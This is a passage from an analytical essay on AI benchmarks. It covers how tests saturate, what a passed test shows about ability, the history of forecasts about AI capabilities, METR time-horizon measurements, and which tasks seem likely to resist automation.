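Two later studies looked only at widely used tests. One of them, *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025), examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used to evaluate their models. At least one company's models had passed 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25 benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. The two older ones were both about video. These figures are weaker evidence that tests rarely last than they seem, because the companies choose which tests to report. They tend to drop a test once their models do well on it, and they may also drop or never adopt tests that make their models look bad.

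*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) classifies 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly saturated, meaning that the top five models' scores were too close to tell apart. Its index is e<sup>−R²</sup>, where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the random error expected in that gap. The index runs from 0 to 1, and 0.7 or more counts as high. For example, if a test has 10,000 questions and the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93%, the expected error is 3.4 percentage points, so R is about 0.6 and the index is 0.70.

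That error seems large for such a long test because the researchers use the square root of the number of questions, so 10,000 questions count as 100. They do this to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With all 10,000 counted, the error would be about a third of a point and the models would be easy to tell apart. When the researchers counted every question, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the index's five bands, so "nearly half" is a rough estimate. A high index also doesn't mean models have solved the test, because five models can be stuck at the same low score.

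In the study, 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, a difference small enough to be chance. But in a model that considered all the factors together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Open-ended questions resisted saturation no better than multiple choice. Private test sets made no clear difference either, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had them. Tests written by experts seemed to hold up better than others of the same age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example, but ARC-AGI-2 had also reached saturation by November 2026.

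Expert effort may keep a benchmark difficult for only a short time. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker notes that FrontierMath's makers worked hard to make it last, yet it was approaching saturation within a year or two. The speaker also notes that new benchmarks can now cost millions of dollars.

Some possible tests remain unsolved mainly because nobody has tried them properly. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests having a model play a complex card game such as Magic: The Gathering many times, to see whether it improves with practice as people do. Existing evidence suggests that models don't, but *RIP classic benchmarks* calls that evidence "surprisingly patchy".

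The record also leaves out methods that failed, because researchers seldom publish them, so search and scale probably look more dependable than they are. Marcus suspects, for example, that DeepMind tried Go with its earlier system for Atari video games, which had no tree search and no built-in rules, and didn't publish the failure. He offers no evidence for this.

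## What a passed test shows about ability

Psychologists had to deal with misleading tests long before AI researchers did. Nobody can observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so psychologists judge a questionnaire about it indirectly. They ask whether the questions cover the whole trait, and whether the results agree with other measures of it, differ from measures of other traits, and predict how people behave outside the test. These checks assess the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures what it claims to. A test can seem to measure an ability without doing so. The RAVEN matrix puzzles, for example, looked like a test of abstract reasoning, but a neural network could pick the answers without seeing the grid.

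### How benchmark designers justify their tests

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often the designers of language-model benchmarks make such a case. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024 for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189 papers. They used a language model to discard most of these as irrelevant. Then 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, the experts recorded what the designers wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they claimed.

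About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% included questions chosen because they were easy to obtain. Only 16% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others couldn't easily tell whether a difference in scores was due to chance. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers claimed.

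These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference.

Convenient test questions can be subtly misleading. Contestants in the AIME mathematics contest can't use calculators, so its questions have numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model that does well on them may still struggle with larger numbers.

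Bean and colleagues advise designers to define the ability, test it separately from other skills, choose representative questions, disclose the limits of reused data, prepare for leaked answers, use statistics, study the errors and justify the final claim. They apply this advice to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths word problems. Solving one takes reading, logic and arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a weakness in any of them. They suggest letting the model answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 − 5, which a program works out, so that a slip in arithmetic doesn't count as bad reasoning. They would also reword some questions and keep others secret, because models did much worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the originals had leaked into training data.

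They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but say that anyone who takes it as a test of logical reasoning needs to justify that further. A score that is good evidence for a narrow claim about ability can therefore be poor evidence for a broader one.

### The probability that a passing system has the ability

Suppose 200 systems take a test and half of them have the target ability. Of the 100 that have it, 90 pass and 10 fail for some unrelated reason. How much a pass shows then depends on how many of the other 100 pass by a shortcut. If 10 do, 90 of the 100 passes come from systems with the ability, so we can be 90% confident that a system that passed has it. If 60 do, only 90 of the 150 passes come from systems with the ability, and our confidence is 60%, not much higher than the 50% before the test.

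In general,

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate with the ability ÷ pass rate without it).

If the odds that a system has the ability start out even, a pass raises them to 9 to 1 in the first case (0.9 ÷ 0.1) and 1.5 to 1 in the second (0.9 ÷ 0.6). The next table uses the same even starting odds and 90% pass rate for systems with the ability.

| Pass rate without the ability | Chance that a system that passes has the ability | Chance that a system that fails has it |
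|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

For human candidates, most tests are near the top of the table. For a machine, nobody knows which row a test belongs in until someone has tried to pass it without the ability. Running a partial-input baseline is one way to try. BERT scored 71% on the test of arguments without seeing the arguments, so that test belongs near the bottom of the table for any system trained the same way.

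How likely a program is to have an ability after passing a test also depends on how likely that was before the test. Anyone who had read the code of Johan Wind's search program for ARC-AGI-1 would have given it perhaps a one in a thousand chance of having a general ability to learn new skills. Even a pass that multiplied the odds by nine would leave that chance below 1%.

### Training towards the test

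Developers can raise the pass rate of systems that lack the ability being tested, often without meaning to. The questions may leak into the training data, or developers may train a model on thousands of similar ones. Bean and colleagues describe a slower process that needs no leak. Researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark and drop the rest, so over the years the remaining techniques come to suit that particular test.

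Reporting only the best of many attempts can make a pass much weaker evidence of ability. As a rough example, suppose a developer whose systems lack the ability builds 20 versions, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, and reports the best. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. A developer whose systems have the ability is almost certain to get a pass in 20 tries. A reported pass therefore gives only 53% confidence that the system has the ability, compared with 90% when each system took the test once. Versions of one system tend to share faults, so the real effect of 20 tries is smaller, but a whole field working on a benchmark for years makes far more than 20.

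Training can also produce the ability itself, in which case the higher score is deserved. After practice on sentence pairs like those in the HANS test, BERT got right some patterns it had never practised but failed completely on another. Testing it only on the practised patterns would not have shown this difference.

Using several tests helps if they don't share a weakness. If two tests each have a 10% pass rate for systems without the ability, and the results are independent, passing both raises confidence from 90% to about 99%. If both contain the same clue, the second pass adds nothing. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that many imperfect benchmarks can together give a good estimate of an ability, much as many survey questions do for a personality trait. But the usual statistical methods for estimating a common ability from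 the scores mostly measure model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so a factor labelled "reasoning" may mostly reflect the number of parameters. Kearns's method estimates size and ability separately, and it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the calculation better than an existing method based on the size-like factor.

Averaging scores over many tests reduces random errors, but not errors that shift every score in the same direction, such as those caused by training on public exam questions.

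### Does it matter how the system does it?

All these calculations take for granted that a system either has the ability or lacks it. Philosophers disagree about what having it consists of.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply. A huge team of programmers lists all the conversations that two people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It can do this for an hour whatever the interrogator types, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, not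 just on the behaviour itself.

Block thinks something can be intelligent without using the human method. If Martians talked and acted as we do but processed information quite differently, he thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. His argument excludes only certain methods, such as looking everything up.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimates that an hour of conversation would need about 10<sup>1500</sup> stored strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and that a counterexample to a definition only has to be possible in principle. That seems right, but it limits how far the argument applies to real machines. No computer could hold the table, so a long conversation on any subject is good evidence that a machine isn't simply looking up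 its replies.

A short published test, however, can be passed from memory. A table of answers to the 273 Winograd sentences would fit on a few pages, and GPT-3 may have memorized many of them from the web, so Block's question about the method was the right one to ask about this test.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues, against Block, that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. On behavioural views like this, a system that performs reliably across enough situations has the ability, however it works. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin develop a version for AI, on which, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models have intentions.

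It is hard to choose which situations a test should cover. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether a man called Kevin can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. If the testers show him only vases from the Yuan dynasty, his success is weak evidence that he can do the same with Ming vases, unless the two kinds are similar enough. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires a model's average score to stay well above a baseline and to survive small changes in wording. This excludes a system that has memorised exact sentences, but a system that fails only in rare situations can still pass. KataGo wins ordinary games of Go but loses to ring attacks, so whether it has the ability depends on whether the relevant situations include opponents who look for weaknesses. The behavioural view doesn't specify which situations to include, so anyone who claims that a system has an ability must specify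 them.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use behavioural evidence to judge intelligence as a whole. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they rank this evidence in three levels. The first is adequate conversation, the second includes gold-medal olympiad results and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary science, which very few people achieve. They conclude that language models had reached the first two levels and therefore have general intelligence, since nobody demands more of an individual person.

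Their argument is much stronger for drawing on many kinds of task than it would be with any single test. The first level adds little, though, because interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiments found GPT-4o no more human than ELIZA. Most of the support comes from the second level, where lookup and simple tricks are far less plausible explanations. Their appeal to how little evidence we ask of people is also less decisive than it seems. We ask for little because we already know a good deal about how human abilities go together, and we know less about this in machines.

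In practice, Block and his opponents would usually agree about a particular machine. The more varied the situations it succeeds in, the harder it is to explain its success by stored answers. Knowing the method is mainly useful for predicting what the machine will do in untried situations.

### Human-centred bias

In objecting to mechanistic chauvinism, Millière and Rathkopf assume that competence requires a general method but not a human one. A small network that learned to add on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2, is a good test of this position. In 2022 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network turned the numbers into rotations around a circle and combined them using trigonometry. No child learns to add this way, but the procedure works for pairs of numbers the network never saw in training, so it would be odd to say the network can't do this kind of addition.

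For a time, the same network also did worse than its general method allowed, because some answers it had memorised earlier in training interfered with the method until further training removed them. Millière and Rathkopf give this as an example of a second bias they call auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a failure always means the ability is missing, when something unrelated may have caused it.

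A model can also fail a test because it was given too little computation. One experimental model had to fill the blank in a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, where the writer "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". Its top choice was "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing, but changed to "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more rounds. Someone who tested it with only a few rounds would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

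Millière and Rathkopf agree that researchers have to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. One might object that human thought is the only proper standard because it is the only undisputed example we have. But if an ability must by definition be carried out by a brain, no experiment could show that a machine has it.

Firestone asks for fair comparisons between people and machines, which may mean giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. His best example concerns patterns of visual noise that image-recognition networks confidently labelled as familiar objects. One network called a pattern of stripes and swirls a crossword puzzle. The answer seems strange partly because the network had to choose from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "stripes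 and swirls". When Firestone and his colleague Zhenglong Zhou gave people labels from the same list, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

Machines sometimes do worse than people even when the comparison is fair. Researchers trained nine networks of the same general type to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine performed at or near chance, although people find the task trivial. The images were clear, and the people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, so Firestone accepts this as a real difference between people and those networks.

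His approach helps less when people disagree about which limits are part of the ability. In the dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 harness, for example, both sides wanted a fair test but disagreed about whether memory belonged to the model or to the software around it.

### Puzzles that models misread

A failed test can mislead as much as a passed one. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (December 2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues asked whether models fail abstract picture puzzles because they reason badly or because they misread the pictures. They first had a model describe each picture in words without seeing the others, so that the descriptions couldn't give away the rule connecting the pictures. A model then tried to solve the puzzle with the descriptions added. GPT-4o's score rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC, a set of smaller and simpler puzzles in the style of ARC, and from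 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, where the solver has to find what one group of drawings has in common and another lacks.

The most striking result came from ACRE, a set of puzzles about which objects make a board light up. The researchers used GPT-4o and a much weaker model, LLaVA-1.5.

| Model that described the pictures | Model that solved the puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% |
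| LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 | 82.5% |
| none | GPT-4o | 93% |

The weak model came close to the strong one when given good descriptions. Its original score of 22% was very weak evidence of whether it could work out which objects mattered.

The researchers also read the models' reasoning on samples of puzzles and traced about 80% of the failures to perception. They assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong, so that figure may include puzzles on which the model would have reasoned badly even if it had read the picture correctly. On 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, adding descriptions cut the perception errors from 39 to 24 but raised the reasoning errors from 5 to 13. GPT-4o apparently still couldn't solve about half of the puzzles it stopped misreading. Some of the improvement may also have come from the extra text, since writing out intermediate steps helps models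 even when they read the picture correctly.

The study also doesn't explain low scores on ARC-AGI itself, because testers usually give models those grids as digits rather than pictures. It does fit Beger and colleagues' finding on ConceptARC that models given pictures often stated the right rule and then produced the wrong grid. GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 were also well out of date by late 2026.

The formula for the odds shows that such failures can be weak evidence that a model can't reason. Suppose that only 20% of the models that can reason pass a picture test, because the others misread the pictures, and that 2% of the models that can't reason also pass. If we start out 50% confident that a model can reason, a pass raises our confidence to 91%, but a failure lowers it only to 45%.

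*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) proposes a more systematic way to locate the source of a model's errors by testing it three times. If a question asks how many red blocks are to the left of a ball, the model first answers normally, then with a correct list of the blocks and their positions, then with a false one. A large gain in accuracy from the correct list suggests that the model can count but had misread the picture. A large loss from the false list suggests that it relies more on the text than on the picture.

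### Checks that raise confidence

Researchers have several ways to check whether a passed test reflects the ability it was meant to measure. Each rules out some alternative explanations well but is nearly useless against others.

| Check | What it helps to rule out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Altered versions of the questions | memorised answers, dependence on exact wording | the change may add a difficulty of its own |
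| Partial input | clues in the part that remains | some clues appear only when the parts are together |
| Reading the system's explanations | unintended rules that happen to fit | the stated rule may not be the one it used |
| Inspecting internal activity | pure lookup, missing concepts | information may be present but unused |
| Unseen families of tasks | practice on similar tasks | an unfamiliar format may cause the failure |
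| Limits on data or actions | gains from scale, blind trial and error | the system may search internally between actions |
| Success at real work | skill that exists only on tests | people may have helped or chosen easy cases |

One extra check can greatly change how confident we are that a system has the ability. A pass on the weak test gave only 60% confidence. Suppose researchers alter the questions and retest the systems that passed, and 80% of those with the ability pass again, compared with 20% of those without it. A second pass multiplies the odds by four, which raises confidence from 60% to 86%, while a failure would instead lower it to 27%.

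Giving a model only part of each question is usually the best first check, because it takes little effort and needs no new questions. But a low score doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a check that hid RAVEN's answer options instead of its grid would have missed the flaw. Altered versions of a test catch more flaws, but critics have to show that the alteration itself didn't cause the lower score. Bean and colleagues suggest separately testing any extra skills the alteration requires. If a shuffled alphabet requires a model to count letters, researchers can first ask it to count letters.

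Inspecting a network can mislead in a similar way, because the network may not use the information researchers find in it. They can check whether it does by disturbing the activity that carries the information, as Erik Jenner and colleagues did with the chess network that looked ahead. Written explanations are much easier to get, but a comparable check is possible only if researchers can use the stated rule to predict which new cases the model will get wrong.

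Success on unseen families of tasks, such as the text games that GPT-6 Astra won, is the strongest evidence of general ability, because leaked answers and practice on the old format don't help much. Limits on moves or examples are less reliable than they look. A program with limited moves can still search inside its own model of a game, as on ARC-AGI-3, and a limit on examples can't remove what a model has already learned from training on much of the web.

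Testing a model on real work removes the need to find a good stand-in for the job, so it is odd that so few benchmarks do it. Harding and Sharadin call the match between a test and the setting where the model will be used "ecological validity". A firm that wants a model to prepare tax returns can have accountants check a random sample of its returns. If the returns are correct, it hardly matters whether the model understands tax law or follows an elaborate set of shortcuts. It matters when the law changes, because the sample contains no returns prepared under the new rules.

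## Forecasting which abilities will resist AI

Predictions about what machines will be able to do have a poor record, whether pessimistic or optimistic. Hofstadter thought a chess program that could beat anyone would need general intelligence, and Hut thought it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. Herbert Simon made the opposite mistake in 1965, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

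### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

Also in 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such optimism in a report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he later expanded into the book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that human skill doesn't consist of following rules. A chess player focuses on the interesting part of the board before calculating anything, and a listener usually grasps the right meaning of an ambiguous sentence without considering the others. Dreyfus thought that people can do this because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of experience in a shared world. A programmer who tried to write these skills down as rules would need more rules to say when each one applied, and those rules would need further rules, without end.

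He also sorted tasks by how well he expected computers to do them. They could already handle simple associations, such as word-for-word translation, and small games with exact rules, such as noughts and crosses. He expected progress to stall in chess, Go and difficult theorem-proving, where the rules are exact but there are too many possibilities to list. He thought digital computers couldn't do tasks that lack exact rules, such as translating ordinary language or recognising varied and distorted patterns.

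In his 1965 report, Dreyfus observed that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later, an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him. He protested, correctly, that he had only described the programs of 1965, but Deep Blue later showed that a machine could win without zeroing in on promising moves as people do. His ordering of tasks by their difficulty for machines was less accurate, since machines learned to translate well and recognise varied patterns years before they could prove difficult theorems.

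They learned from examples, though, not from hand-written rules, so Dreyfus's main argument held up better than his forecasts. It was a good argument against hand-written rules, but for too long he treated it as an argument against computers in general. In the 1992 edition of the book, he accepted that it did not apply to neural networks, but doubted that they would generalise as people do without similar bodies and needs. KataGo's trouble with rings is the kind of failure he had in mind.

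### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, by arguing that evolution has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years but abstract reasoning for very little time. Reasoning feels hard to people because humans are new to it, and a machine may be able to do it with a fairly simple mechanism.

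In 1994, the psychologist Steven Pinker used this to forecast that machines would threaten stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades. He was right about gardeners and cooks, but receptionists look less safe now that software can hold a conversation.

Moravec himself expected the resistance to end. In 1998 he estimated that matching the retina, which weighs about 0.02 grams, would take a billion computer instructions a second. The brain weighs about 1,500 grams, or 75,000 times as much, so he estimated that matching it would take roughly 100 trillion instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s, and a top gaming graphics card of 2022 came close. He didn't expect robots with human abilities until about 2040, so it's too early to judge that part of his forecast.

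The paradox has some exceptions. By 2015 neural networks made fewer errors than a trained person on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, although seeing is one of the old skills. Language models got good at everyday conversation, which comes easily to people, before they got good at olympiad mathematics. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. People notice the tasks where humans and machines differ and ignore those that are easy or hard for both, so the pattern may come from the choice of examples.

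Melanie Mitchell's 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* uses the paradox to explain why researchers keep promising too much. One of the four fallacies she describes is assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines. She repeats Gary Marcus's example of charades, which children can play but which demands far more varied skills than Go. Another fallacy is treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, which Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree is making progress towards the moon. The other two are describing programs with words such as "understand", which mislead even the programmers, and assuming that intelligence doesn't need a body.

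Mitchell gave no dates, so nobody can score the paper as a forecast. Her warning about words still seems right. Her point about narrow tasks has held up less well, because training systems only to predict text turned out to be a step towards many other abilities.

### Forecasts with dates

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, and the median answers included these:

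| Task | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | about 2022 | by 2024 robots could fold mixed laundry, but slowly |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | ChatGPT could by the end of 2022 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | a limited driverless service began in Texas in 2025 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | about 2050 | 2025 |
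| Prove theorems good enough for a top journal | about 2060 | 2026 at the latest |

The surveyed researchers predicted that AI would handle laundry a little too early and mathematics decades too late. Only some of them answered each question, and small changes in wording changed the answers greatly. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but predicted that automating every occupation would take 122 years. When Grace's team surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the median date for the first of these milestones was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before.

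Professional forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. The best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, and Steinhardt thought the 2025 forecast was surprisingly high. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% in 2024.

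Progress also beat the forecast on MMLU, a broad exam, where the best system scored 67.5% and forecasters had expected 57.1%. But on a test of recognising images altered to fool the network, the best system scored 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%. Robustness against an opponent was the only ability that lagged behind the forecasts, and KataGo remained weak in the same way.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute has since set up a standing panel of several hundred experts, but most of its published questions concern 2027, 2030 or later, so it is too early to score them.

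Some recent forecasts have been more accurate. In December 2025, ARC Prize predicted that AI reasoning would improve in 2026 through loops in which a model repeatedly revises its own answer. This was right, but too vague to be a difficult forecast. In January, the researcher Ajeya Cotra made a precise forecast about a measure called the time horizon.

### The length of task a model can do

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it hires people to do a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt each one several times, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and a thousand one-hour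 maths problems still count as one-hour tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes and horizons had been doubling every seven months. This well-known trend underestimated progress, although many people thought it alarmist. It implied a horizon of about six hours by November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. The best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

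In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) started her forecast from the best horizon in January, which was about five hours. Two doublings in a year would make it 20, and she raised this to 24 because progress seemed to be speeding up. She gave a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low. The March estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, but the November result also suggests that her forecast was too low, since a working week is more than 24 hours. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had changed the tasks.

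The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the estimated horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tenfold increases in the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

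### When a test falls and when the ability is useful

Those who made early promises about self-driving cars mistook success on a test for readiness for use. In 2004 no vehicle finished a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. In 2005 five did, and in 2007 six finished a 60-mile course with traffic on a closed base. But Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, and then only around Phoenix. In 2019 Elon Musk had promised a million robotaxis within about a year.

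A 60-mile course can show that a car handles junctions. But American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a car could do well on the course and still be far more dangerous than a human driver.

The pessimists were wrong about driving too. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something hard to reduce to rules. Six years later Google revealed that its cars had driven 140,000 miles, with people on board to take over. By April 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Each side was right at some point about whether machines could drive, so a forecast also needs to say when.

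In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Networks did match radiologists on some benchmarks. But Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. One study she cites found that radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. Hinton later said that he had meant only image analysis and had got the timing wrong. The benchmarks are also somewhat suspect, because a text-only model beat radiologists on a chest X-ray test without seeing the X-rays.

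Software work now shows a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of models' time horizons with data on tasks that OpenAI and Google staff give their own companies' models. According to Faisal, the time horizon on these tasks at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The METR-style estimates for the same models were about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

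Some of this gap may come from how tasks are timed. METR's testers are new to each task. Suppose a bug takes a newcomer two hours to fix and the code's author 15 minutes. A model that can only just fix it has a horizon of two hours if measured by the newcomer's time, as METR does, and 15 minutes if measured by the author's. If the companies based their times on their own experienced staff, that alone could account for a factor of eight. Staff may also give models tasks that nobody could do as described, an objection Naam discusses. The rest of the gap probably reflects real weakness in the models. METR's tasks are tidy and a program can mark them, and METR has found that models do worse when the work is messier or when people judge the whole result.

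A useful system often has to succeed far more than 80% of the time, and nobody has a good way to measure reliability that high. METR (2026) points out that if 2% of the tasks in a test were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

Whether a forecast looks too fast or too slow can depend on the measure. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI speeding up its own development. Naam calculates that it overstates the horizon on real work by a factor of more than 100. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that events are several months ahead of the scenario, because METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. Both could be right, since people may get a great deal of help from a system that can't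 work alone for long. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to speed up a program as much as people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight hours.

### Which tasks hold out

*ARC-AGI-3*, the March 2026 paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, offered a rule for predicting which work would resist automation. According to the paper, reasoning models can automate any field in which the underlying model already has enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. Both conditions are expensive to meet, so the paper expected automation to come first where it would be profitable. It added that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach.

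By December, OpenAI had announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a mathematician at Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Both results fitted the rule, because mathematics has an enormous literature and proofs that a computer can check, but they went far beyond what most readers of the March paper would have expected. They will count as paradigm-shifting if the proofs contain ideas that change how mathematicians work, which will take longer to find out.

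ARC-AGI-3 fits this rule less well. Its hidden games were supposed to be unlike anything in training, yet ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% by September. Practice on other games could explain the score if it gave the model enough knowledge, but "enough" has to mean more than whatever the successful model had. Otherwise the rule would fit any result and couldn't forecast one.

The half about checking is easier to test, and the best evidence comes from METR's tasks without automatic marking. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are among the clearest human leads left in late 2026, though there were few such tasks, and the lead is shrinking.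 Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above" the bar on designing evaluations, according to Faisal, whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

The way researchers use AI supports the same conclusion. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for each day of their own, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that they rarely used agents for high-level planning. This is weaker evidence than METR's, since people may do the planning themselves because they like it or don't trust anyone else with it.

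Machines learned to write essays and hold conversations early, even though neither can be checked exactly, because they could imitate billions of examples that people had already written. The lack of an exact check therefore seems to matter most when there is also little to imitate. Choosing a research direction is one such case, since people seldom write down their reasoning and the result may take years to arrive.

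A shortage of training data is, by itself, a poor predictor of which abilities will resist AI, because the data can sometimes be generated. AlphaZero learned from games it played against itself, and developers could generate millions of ARC-style puzzles. A shortage is a better predictor when the data has to be collected in the real world, which is one reason to expect physical work to resist AI for longer.

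Robots provide some evidence for that. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, simulated robots had to do 50 household chores, and the winning entry earned about 26% of the available credit. People had recorded 10,000 demonstrations by steering the same simulated robot, so its body could do the chores and the weakness was in its software. Robots may have improved a lot since then. Driving is also physical, but companies automated it in some cities after years of collecting data, so physical tasks seem to delay automation more than they prevent it.

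Length has turned out to be the weakest of these predictors, at least for software. In 20 months, the longest tasks a model can finish went from under an hour to more than a day. Long projects may remain hard for reasons that have little to do with their length. METR notes that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts for months involves other people. A model that can finish self-contained three-year tasks might still be unable to take over a three-year job, because it would have to find out what a manager wants and notice when that changes.

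### ARC-AGI-4

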